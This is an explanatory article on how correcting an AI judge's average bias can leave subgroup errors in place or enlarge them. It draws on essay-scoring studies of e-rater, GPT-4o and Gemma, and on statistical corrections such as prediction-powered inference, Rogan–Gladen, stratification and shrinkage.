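# Whether correcting the average bias of AI feedback erases minority and subgroup preferences

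## What correcting an AI judge on average does

An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer, or chooses the better of two, in place of a human rater. Developers use these scores and choices, called AI feedback, to compare and train AI systems. Human rating is slow and expensive, and a judge can grade thousands of answers at little cost.

Many of an AI judge's errors lean in the same direction. The usual correction estimates the average error by comparing the judge's scores with a sample of human judgments, then subtracts that error from every score. This corrects the average, but the scores may still be wrong for speakers of a particular language, people with minority values or an uncommon kind of task. A group that supplies a tenth of the data has little influence on the average.

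### Judges and reward models

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is a simple case of using an AI judge for measurement. OpenAI and 262 doctors wrote 5,000 medical scenarios in 49 languages. An AI system answers them, and a second model, GPT-4.1, scores the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. This overall figure doesn't show how well they agreed in each language.

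In training, AI feedback replaces comparisons that people used to make. Under the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Scores are usually related to choices by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r1 − r2), where r1 and r2 are the answers' scores and σ is a function that converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

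Developers increasingly let an AI judge make the comparisons (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*). Anthropic uses a variant of this method. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's model, Claude, critiques and revises its own responses against written principles during training, so that Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone.

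### Why the errors are systematic

An AI judge can make mistakes because it lacks knowledge or because something irrelevant influences it. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for irrelevant influences and calls the rest judgment error. The distinction matters less for groups, because judgment errors can also fall on one group. For example, when a judge makes errors because it reads one language poorly, they all affect speakers of that language.

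Researchers have studied three biases most closely:

- Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt; across 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found departures from an even split that ran from 0.002 to 0.192.
- Length bias is a preference for longer answers whatever they contain; when Zhou and colleagues lengthened the worse answer of a pair and trimmed the better one, their 18 judges reversed between 11% and 74% of the verdicts they had previously got right.
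- Own-family preference is a preference for answers from the judge's own model or its relatives; on 620 clinical questions, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked the same answers, by 1.22 places out of eight on average.

Better models still make these errors, but less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of the two answers flipped 32.0% of verdicts from a small Qwen model and 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts from stronger MiniMax models.

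The errors also vary with the material, and sometimes change direction. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the second answer in 273 of the 329 cases where order changed its verdict. The two tests differed in more than their questions, so this contrast is only suggestive. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) offers a closer comparison, in which a single model favoured the second statement in one study but showed almost no preference for either position in another.

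Averages can hide a judge's biases. GPT-4.1-mini, a second judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed no significant overall lean towards either position, yet 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect when tested individually. The same can happen with length bias. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between extra length and the verdict on ordinary pairs of answers was close to zero for both Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, so that a fair judge would call a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3 favoured the longer answer by 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter by 0.12.

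### The algebra of one shared correction

A mean-level correction starts from a human-labelled sample, a small set of items with both a judge score and a human reference label. The mean error is the average of the judge's score minus the human label across this sample. The correction subtracts it from every score the judge gives, including those on the many items no human has seen. More elaborate versions fit and remove an effect, such as that of length, and still count as mean-level corrections if every group shares the same fitted effect. Xia and colleagues point out that merely mixing a small number of human comparisons into a large volume of AI ones does not in general correct the bias.

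Suppose the items fall into groups, by language for instance. Write p_g for the share of items in group g and b_g for the judge's average error in that group. The mean error is then

b = Σ p_g b_g

and after the correction each group keeps an error of b_g − b. Weighted by the group shares, these remainders sum to b − b = 0. Anyone who checks the corrected scores against human labels over all items together will find no error, however large the remainders are.

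Two examples with groups of 90% and 10% show what can happen. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Example | Group | Share | Error before | Mean error | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | 90% | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| A | Small | 10% | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| B | Large | 90% | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| B | Small | 10% | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.18 |

In example A, the judge scores everyone too high and the small group much too high. The correction removes only a small part of the small group's error.

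Example B is worse for the small group. Suppose human raters give each group's answers an average score of 0.60. The judge gives the large group 0.70 and the small group 0.50, which makes 0.68 overall, so the correction subtracts 0.08 from every score to bring the overall average to 0.60. The large group's average falls to 0.62, close to the human score. The small group's average, which was already too low, falls to 0.42.

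After the correction, the remaining error for a group with share p of the items equals (1 − p) times the gap between its own original error and the average error of everyone else. In both examples, the small group supplies one tenth of the items and the gap is 0.20, so the group ends 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 away from the human labels. Subtracting the average error cannot narrow the gap, because it moves both groups by the same amount, and it leaves the majority's error near zero.

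The correction increases a group's error when b and b_g have opposite signs, or when they have the same sign and b is more than twice b_g in size. It also gives an error of −b to any group that the judge had scored accurately. In example A, b is exactly twice b_g for the large group, so that group's error changes sign but stays the same size.

### What "erase" can mean

The charge that averaged corrections erase minorities covers several different complaints, and they need different evidence.

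The mildest claim is that the correction leaves a group's error in place, as in example A. Establishing it requires comparing corrected scores with human labels from within the group. Machine-scored essays, multilingual judges and reward models that score African American English all bear on this claim. Statistical estimators that rely on a small human-labelled sample are also relevant, because a sample of 300 items holds only about 30 from a group that makes up 10% of the data.

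A more serious objection is that the correction enlarges a group's error, as in example B. A gap between groups after correction doesn't prove this, because the gap was there before. Testing the objection requires knowing the sign and size of the group's error before correction. Essay scores matched to the human average can provide that comparison. Length corrections raise the same issue when they assume that length has the same effect on everyday questions as on uncommon tasks that call for long answers. Methods that treat agreement among several judges as the standard carry a related risk, because if most judges share an error about some group, the accurate judge appears faulty.

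Majority voting on the human reference labels can also erase a group's preference before an AI judge sees the answers. If nine raters prefer one answer and a tenth prefers the other, the label records only the first answer as preferred. A judge that agrees with the label has zero error, so there is nothing to correct. Such pooled labels are common. For one of its datasets, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) combined the individual votes on each comparison by majority and discarded ties. This problem applies directly when raters disagree because they hold different values.

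Multicalibration requires a judge's stated probabilities to match human choices within every group in a chosen collection. It can reduce errors that a correction shared across groups left in place or enlarged, but it cannot recover a preference that the label omits. A model trained on corrected AI feedback can have all of these problems, because it learns from whatever signal remains.

### The case for correcting on average

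There is good evidence that mean-level correction produces an unbiased average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared confidence intervals built from raw judge scores with intervals built from corrected ones. Where the judge's bias was substantial, the raw intervals missed the true value every time. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, for every judge and dataset. They were wide for a proportion, at 0.27 to 0.30 on average, but still more useful than narrow intervals that miss the true value.

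Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar result using exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, two models' true scores differed by only 0.003. Raw scores from two judges put the first model behind by 0.046 and 0.038, and both gaps appeared statistically significant. The correction that performed best, which was fitted separately to each model, brought the estimated differences to −0.009 and −0.008, with intervals that included the true difference.

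The algebra also supports the practice, because subtracting b always lowers the average squared group error, weighted by group shares, by exactly b². In example B it drops from 0.0100 to 0.0036. The small group ends up worse off, but the mean error is still the best single number to subtract if every item counts equally. Correcting each group separately requires labels from each group, and a rare group may have too few to estimate its error well.

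Evaluators often only need to know which of two systems is better. If the judge makes the same error on both systems' answers within each group, the errors cancel in the comparison, both within each group and overall. Evaluators can design their tests to make this more likely. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge answers that GPT-5.1 had written under different set-ups, so that the judge's preference for its own model family favoured neither side. It also compared the set-ups query by query so that leftover noise would cancel. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same work by a GPT-5.5 coding agent and a Sonnet 4.6 one. Changing the judge moved scores by about 4% of the full range and altered some borderline decisions, but both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, which may be enough for a developer choosing between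 the two for general use.

The cancellation fails when the judge's error depends on which system wrote the answer. On Fiedler's biology questions, the first model was truly ahead by 0.048, but both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in the second model's answers. One judge's raw scores put the first model behind by 0.127, and a correction shared by the two models put it behind by 0.330. The shared correction widened the gap because it rescaled the scores as well as shifting them, whereas subtraction alone would have left the gap unchanged. Fitting the same rescaling separately to each model gave differences of −0.002 with one judge and −0.066 with the other, with intervals too wide to be useful. Only the method that had done best on mathematics identified the right winner, and it overstated the lead at about 0.14.

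Cancellation also doesn't help when checking whether a system serves one group worse than another, or when holding every group to the same pass mark. Both uses compare scores across groups, where the full gap remains. In training, the outcome depends on what defines the group. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change r1 − r2, the difference between two answers' rewards, so it changes no preference between them. An error tied to the question's language also drops out, because both answers share the question. But an error tied to a feature of the answer, such as its dialect or length, remains in the difference and affects training.

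## Essay scoring: machine marks matched to the human average

Essay marking provides the longest record of how correcting the average score affects groups. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, was using a program called e-rater on GRE essays years before chatbots could mark essays. At that time, each candidate wrote two essays, one taking a position on an issue and one assessing an argument, and trained raters marked them on a 6-point scale.

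*Automated Essay Scoring with the E-rater System* describes how E-rater, which isn't a language model, measures features such as word choice, grammar, organisation and topical vocabulary and combines them into a score. ETS trains E-rater on essays that people have already marked, then scales the program's scores so that their mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) match those of the human scores.

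Scaling made the average scores match, as intended. In a trial of 17,356 essays summarised in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), human raters and e-rater both averaged 2.95 on argument essays and 2.97 on issue essays. But their averages differed on the 555 of 6,708 argument essays (about 8%) that answered one kind of question, which asked whether a recommendation would have its predicted result. Human raters gave those essays 3.10 on average and e-rater gave them 2.95, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations.

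### Gaps by country and ethnicity

The gaps between groups of people were sometimes larger. When ETS evaluated e-rater for the GRE in 2012, the overall difference from human scores was 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. ETS preferred differences of no more than 0.05 for any subgroup and would accept up to 0.10. E-rater scored issue essays from China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, and argument essays by African American test takers as much as 0.18 lower, both well outside those limits. The overall averages already almost matched the human ones, so shifting every score by the same amount would have corrected almost nothing.

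In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared scores by gender, ethnicity and country, and found nearly identical human and machine averages for most groups. The notable exception was mainland China, whose essays the machine scorer, e-rater, overrated. It didn't overrate essays from other Asian countries, or even from Taiwan, where people speak the same language, so first language alone can't explain the gap.

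The pattern was different on the TOEFL, ETS's test of English for non-native speakers. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL scores for students from Taiwan as well as from mainland China, Hong Kong and Korea, possibly because some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed when these were off-topic, but the program gave credit for the structure.

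Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistical analysis and human review to look for the cause of the GRE gaps. They hypothesized that e-rater and human raters combine an essay's strengths and weaknesses differently. E-rater scores an essay as a weighted sum of its features, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, where one serious fault can limit the score whatever the essay's other merits.

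This could produce a group error. Suppose an essay deserves 6 for organisation and 2 for language. With equal weights, a linear scoring program gives it 4, but a rater who never goes above 3 when the language is poor gives it 3. Both would give 4 to an essay that deserves 4 on each count. If most essays are about as good in language as in organisation, the program can match the human average closely while overrating a group whose essays are well organised but full of language errors. This explanation fits another of Ramineni and Williamson's findings, noted by Barkaoui and Woodworth, that e-rater seemed less severe on language than the human raters. It fits the Chinese essays better than the African American ones, which e-rater marked too low.

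### Using the machine only as a check

ETS kept the human score and used e-rater only to check it, rather than estimating a separate correction for each country. One rater marks the essay, and if e-rater's score is within half a point, the rater's score stands. If the gap is larger, a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human scores, leaving out e-rater's.

ETS allowed two human raters to differ by a full point, but it set a tighter half-point limit for e-rater because, under that limit, no subgroup showed a score difference large enough to flag. The tighter limit required more human marking. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score, with some groups needing this more often than others. If the standard deviation is about 0.9 points, as in the trial above, an error of 0.60 standard deviations is slightly more than half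 a point, which is enough by itself to send a typical essay to a second reader.

Even a check can let a little bias through. If e-rater overrates a group, its scores will tend to differ from those of raters who were too harsh on that group's essays and match those of raters who were too generous. Only the essays scored too harshly then go to another reader, which pushes the group's average up slightly. In practice the effect seems to have been small. Ramineni and Williamson report that the check prevented any adverse impact on test takers' scores. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the program to imitate training on a less able group of test takers. The number of essays needing another reader rose by 5% to 8%, yet agreement on the overall writing score improved.

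Averaging human and machine scores would give weaker protection than the check. With equal weights, half of e-rater's error would pass into the final mark, or up to 0.30 standard deviations for the Chinese issue essays. Bridgeman and colleagues took their results as support for the check over averaging, but ETS researchers Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later made an empirical case for combining human and machine scores on the same GRE essays.

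### Adding 0.9 to GPT-4o's scores

A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot has neither the scaling nor the check. Johnson and Zhang (2024) tested scoring without either in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 13,121 argumentative essays by American school students and the scoring guide that human raters had used, but no marked examples. The Hechinger Report published results from their June 2024 draft, in which the human average was 3.7 and GPT-4o's was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 6.

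The difference between the average human and GPT-4o scores was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. It was about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o. Neither the raters nor the model was given the students' ethnicity.

Adding 0.9 to every score makes the overall average match the human one and reduces the error for white, Black and Hispanic students to about zero. The average for Asian American students rises to 4.1, which is still 0.2 below their human average. Before rounding, the extra deduction for these students was closer to a quarter of a point. This is the milder kind of failure, because the shift removes about four fifths of the Asian American error and leaves none of these four groups worse off.

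Part of the gap may arise because GPT-4o rarely gives any essay top marks. Human raters awarded 732 sixes and GPT-4o awarded three. Asian American students had the highest average in the collection, so this would lower their scores the most, however GPT-4o judged their writing otherwise. If so, it might help to match the spread of the scores as well as the average, as ETS did with e-rater. Increasing each GPT-4o score's distance from the average by half, and then moving the average to 3.7, would raise the Asian American average from 3.2 to 4.3. But a hypothetical group with a human average of 3.4 and a GPT-4o average of 2.5, the usual gap of 0.9, would end up at 3.25. That is 0.15 too low, whereas simply adding 0.9 would have matched the human average.

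Whether the error raises or lowers a group's scores also depends on the program. E-rater overrated Asian students on the TOEFL. The Hechinger Report describes an experimental program from a 2021 competition, built on the older language model BERT, that gave Asian Americans higher marks than human raters did on a reading test. A school that changes its scoring software can't assume that an adjustment made for the old program still helps.

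Marked examples don't remove every group difference. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o three marked examples with each task and had it score 5,592 essays from the same collection, about a tenth of them by non-native English speakers. In separate sessions, they had it predict each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native speaker. Among writers whose language background it predicted correctly, its scores for non-native speakers were 0.21 points further from the human scores than its scores for native speakers. Among the other writers, its scores were slightly more accurate for non-native speakers. Gender made little difference.

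The experiment can't establish that GPT-4o marks people differently once it recognises them as non-native, because it guessed the writers' backgrounds and scored their essays separately. Essays with strong traces of another language may be both easier to identify as non-native and harder to score. The 0.21 is also a difference in the size of errors, whether too high or too low, and a single shift in scores can't remove errors that go in both directions.

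### Eleven first languages on the TOEFL

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, divided non-native writers by first language, using 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from each of 11 languages. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, scored the essays after Gayed trained it further on 480 human-marked essays about two other topics. The public data doesn't include the original human marks, only whether raters placed each essay in the low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4.0 to 5.0) band.

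Gemma put 77.79% of the essays in the right band and missed by two bands only twice. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes larger misses more heavily, was 0.702, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy barely changed across the eight essay topics or across languages, ranging from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers. A developer who compared only these figures would probably see no problem.

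Within each band, Gemma gave higher scores to speakers of four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. It does not show in the totals because the same tendency raises accuracy in one band and lowers it in another. Gemma correctly placed 92% of medium-band essays and 52% of high-band essays by Japanese speakers. For German speakers the figures were 64% and 86%.

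The table lists each language's average offset, in standard deviations from the mean of its band, and the share of its essays that human raters placed in the high band.

| First language | Gemma's offset within bands | Essays in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% |
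| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% |

The offsets add up to zero because Gayed measured each one from the average of all languages. They are what would remain if the mean were corrected perfectly in every band.

The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets had opposite signs. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and their offset was negative.

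It is harder to say whether the offsets are errors. A band covers a full point, so the human raters might have given two essays in the high band 4.0 and 5.0. If German speakers' essays cluster near the top of the band and Japanese speakers' near the bottom, an accurate judge should score the German speakers' essays higher. Gayed leaves open whether the offsets reflect real differences in quality, a response to features of the writing that shouldn't count, or both.

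The last column of the table suggests that at least part of the offsets reflects real differences in essay quality. The four languages with the largest share of high-band essays also have the four highest offsets, and the order is similar throughout. This would be expected if Gemma's scores reflected differences in quality that three bands are too coarse to record. It doesn't rule out bias, since a judge could also give undeservedly high marks to the groups that do best.

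The band labels show that Gemma's disagreement with the human raters varies by language. Of the essays that raters placed in the low band, Gemma put 52% of those by speakers of the four European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian speakers. But this comparison has the same weakness, because a low-band essay that earned 2.0 is more likely to move into a higher band than one that earned 1.0. The labels can't show the size of any group's error in points, which a correction for that language would need.

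Some evidence suggests that the German result is not unique to Gemma. Gayed reports that in 2025 Liu, Qi and Lu trained a version of GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection, and that it also overrated German speakers most among four language groups, by 0.29 standard deviations. Their human scores were the same three bands, however, so the agreement between the two studies can't settle the question of the essays' real quality.

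### Comparisons that found small differences

Other researchers have found little to correct. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open and closed models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on essays by learners of English, giving each model three marked examples. The models' errors were similar for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for writers aged up to 25 and those over 25, especially on argumentative essays and letters. On commentaries and suggestions, some models showed differences of up to 5%, which Oketch and colleagues consider relatively mild. Yang and colleagues also cite Yancey and others (2023), who tested GPT-4 on short essays and found no significant difference by gender or first language.

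These results are a good reason not to assume that every AI judge has a large group error. They are weaker evidence that no group has one, because the "Asian" category averages over different groups. In Gayed's data, Hindi speakers had an offset of +0.29 and Korean speakers had an offset of −0.34. A group with equal numbers of each would have an average offset of about −0.03, which would make the scoring look fair to both. If ETS had reported E-rater's results for mainland China and Taiwan together, the difference between them would have been hidden in the same way.

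### When the human scores may be wrong

So far, every gap has been measured with the human score as the right answer. Ramineni and Williamson instead asked whether the differences on the GRE came from faults in e-rater, the human scoring, or both.

ETS had some evidence in favour of e-rater, whose scores generally correlated better than human scores with outside measures, including results on the other GRE sections and undergraduate grades. But those correlations pool all test takers, so a program can do well on them while overrating essays from one country. If memorised paragraphs explain the inflated TOEFL scores, the error is mostly e-rater's, because the human raters noticed that the essays were off-topic.

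Lower human scores for a group don't prove that the raters are biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that Black students' scores in American public schools may reflect inequities in schooling as well as rater bias. It therefore examines only whether ChatGPT treated groups differently from the human raters, not whether either was fair.

When human raters are biased against a group, applying the same correction to every score can protect that group better than fitting a separate correction to it. Suppose the machine scores everyone accurately, but human raters mark one tenth of the essays 0.2 points too low because of how the writers use English. Compared with the human scores, the machine appears to overrate those essays by 0.2 points and all essays by an average of 0.02. Matching the overall human average subtracts 0.02 from every score,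 which does little harm. Matching the human average for the group subtracts 0.2 from each of its scores and reproduces the raters' bias in full.

For the TOEFL essays, Gayed proposes obtaining the original marks or having someone rate a sample again. Either would show whether Gemma's offsets match differences that human raters see within a band, but would not reveal a bias that the old and new raters share. Detecting such a bias would require a measure independent of these marks, such as how well the same students later wrote in their university courses.

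## Judge scores corrected with a small human-labelled sample

ETS could compare e-rater with human marks on thousands of essays, but teams that evaluate AI systems often have only a few hundred human labels, or a few dozen, alongside many thousands of judge scores. Two statistical methods combine these labels and scores. Prediction-powered inference adds a confidence interval to the mean-level correction described earlier. The older Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts the judge's pass rate using how often it passes bad answers and fails good ones. Either method can produce an accurate overall score from a mediocre judge, but neither guarantees an accurate score for a group within the data.

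### The two corrections

Suppose an AI judge marks 6,000 of 10,000 answers as good and the rest as bad. People label a random 200 of the 10,000 and call 100 good and 100 bad. The judge had marked 90 of those good answers and 30 of those bad answers as good.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the formula

estimate = j − d

where j is the judge's average over all items and d is the mean error in the human-labelled sample. Here j is 0.60. In the sample the judge approved 120 of 200 answers (0.60) and people approved 100 (0.50), so d is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.50. The confidence interval allows for random error in both j and d. Xia and colleagues build the same kind of correction into a training objective.

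Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI judges. It needs the judge's sensitivity, q1, which is the share of good answers it approves, and its specificity, q0, which is the share of bad answers it rejects. The formula is

estimate = (j + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

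In the example, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7. The judge approves 30% of bad answers, so j would be 0.30 if every answer were bad and 0.90 if every answer were good. The observed j of 0.60 is halfway between, and the formula gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The denominator measures how well the judge tells good answers from bad ones, from 0 for a judge that guesses to 1 for a perfect judge. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies any random error.

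PPI is unbiased if the human-labelled items are a random sample of the items being scored. Its estimates are then right on average over many repeated samples, however poor the judge and however small the sample. The correction can go wrong when the labelled items come from somewhere else, for instance because users' queries have changed since people labelled them, as Divekar (2026) notes in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*.

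Rogan–Gladen can be used when the share of good answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the new data, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the new answers were good, while the share in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not. Rogan–Gladen also requires a judge that does better than chance. With few labels, errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity introduce some bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

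Both methods take the human label as the truth, so neither can restore a preference that a pooled label omits. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to a subgroup

Applying an overall correction to one group uses labels from one population to correct scores in another. PPI then gives the right answer only if the judge's average error in the group equals its average error overall. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the group to match the overall figures.

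The table shows what happens when these conditions fail. The large group supplies 90% of the items and the small group 10%, and the human-labelled sample is large enough to make random error negligible. In case 1, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for both groups, but a larger share of the small group's answers are good. In case 2, half of each group's answers are good, but the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.6 for the small group.

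| Case | Group | Human average | Judge's average | After PPI | After Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Small | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.756 | 0.900 |
| 2 | Large | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.515 | 0.526 |
| 2 | Small | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.365 | 0.263 |

Both methods get the overall average exactly right in both cases. In case 1, PPI more than doubles the small group's error, even though the judge is as accurate for one group as for the other, on both good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with these error rates overestimates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%. Two groups can therefore have opposite errors just because one gives better answers. Rogan–Gladen removes the error for both groups in this case.

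In case 2 Rogan–Gladen does the most damage. The small group's approval rate is low because the judge fails to recognise good answers, but the method treats the low rate as a sign of bad answers, and the division then magnifies the mistake. Tuning PPI can't avoid the problem. A common variant, PPI++, starts from the human average in the sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's overall average and its average in the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, setting it to 0 leaves only the human average, and analysts choose the value that minimises random error. Fiedler proves that such a correction carries over to another population without bias only if λ = 1 / (q0 + q1 − 1), which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen, with the same assumption about error rates.

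That assumption fails between AI systems, the closest comparison available here. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, GPT-4o-mini compared answers from Claude Opus 4 with those from three other models. Its estimated specificity was 0.74 when the other model was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B, though each figure came from only about 50 human-labelled comparisons. On the biology questions described earlier, Fiedler found that one judge's value of q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, which is close to guessing, for the other's.

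### The price of a separate correction

Correcting each group with its own labels would restore both guarantees within the group, at the price of more random error.

If the judge-minus-human difference has variance v across items, its average over n labels has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(v/n). The judge in the worked example disagrees with people on a fifth of the answers, which gives a variance of 0.19, rounded to 0.2 here. With 500 labels, the overall correction has a standard error of √(0.2/500) = 0.02. A group that makes up 5% of the items has about 25 of those labels, so the standard error of its own correction is √(0.2/25), or about 0.09.

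A separate correction therefore helps only if the shared one leaves the group with an error larger than about 0.09. The small groups in examples A and B, which were still 0.18 away from the human labels, would benefit from a separate correction even with 25 labels. For a group left with an error of 0.05, a separate correction would usually move the score further from the truth. Reducing the group's standard error to 0.02 would take 500 labels from that group alone, or 10,000 drawn at random from everyone.

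Past a certain point, more judge scores can't make up for missing human labels. Divekar estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant, using 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding the judge's scores cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about the same gain as raising the number of human-labelled queries from 30 to 48. But 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same result as 60,000, because by then almost all the remaining error came from the small human sample.

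The judge adds even less in the worked example. With 25 labels, the standard error is 0.10 without the judge, 0.087 with PPI and 0.079 with PPI++. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4, and considers anything below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example, at 0.375, is just below the recommended minimum. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. A random sample would need 300 labels to include 15 from a 5% group on average.

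### Correcting within strata

Stratified PPI divides the items into non-overlapping sets called strata, corrects the judge's average within each one, and averages the results, weighted by stratum size. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* because a judge may be reliable on one kind of question, such as the capital of France, and unreliable on another, such as the best way to cook a hamburger. Each stratum has its own λ, so the estimate can rely less on the judge in strata where the judge is less reliable.

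Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, stratifying never makes the overall estimate noisier than PPI++ with the same λ, provided labels are allocated in proportion to the strata's sizes. On a collection of multilingual summaries, a version that gave more labels to uncertain strata produced as narrow an interval with 300 human labels as 600 would give without a judge.

The strata in these tests were ten bands of the judge's own scores, but they could also be languages or dialects. Either way, the method is designed to improve the overall average. With 20 groups of equal size and 25 labels each, every group's correction would have a standard error of about 0.09. The random errors partly cancel when the groups are combined, so the overall standard error would still be 0.02, but each group's estimate, reported separately, would keep all of its random error.

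Much of the benefit comes from sampling proportionately across the range of judge scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted items into ten bands by judge score, labelled a proportionate number from each, and averaged the human labels without any correction. Adding the best possible linear correction would have lowered the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. On the preference data, estimating a separate correction for each band raised the squared error by 2.7% to 8.6%.

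Using too many strata can leave each with very few labels. In one test, Liu and colleagues had 100 labels and four types of task. Splitting each type into ten bands made 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels, and five bands per type worked better. Dividing the data by language, dialect and task at once would cause the same shortage. Multicalibration, which *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies to AI judges, allows groups to overlap.

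### Shrinking group corrections towards the overall one

Shrinkage uses a weighted average of the shared correction and the group's own. The best weight depends on how much group errors really vary. If they have a standard deviation of τ around the mean error, the weight on the group's own correction should be

τ² / (τ² + v/n)

This ignores the small random error in the shared correction. For a group with 25 labels and v = 0.2, a spread of τ = 0.05 gives a weight of 0.24 and a typical error after shrinkage of 0.044, compared with 0.05 for the shared correction and 0.09 for the separate one. If τ is 0.15, the weight rises to 0.74 and the typical error is 0.077, again lower than with either alternative.

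Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, developed a version for estimating many averages at once. They first correct each group's average with PPI++, then pull it towards the judge's uncorrected average for that group. The uncorrected average has little random error because it is based on many items. The strength of the pull depends on how accurate the judge appears to be across all the groups. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach to users' ratings of AI answers. It groups the answers by topic and uses information from the other topics to help estimate those with few ratings, but it uses the topic estimates only to correct the overall figure.

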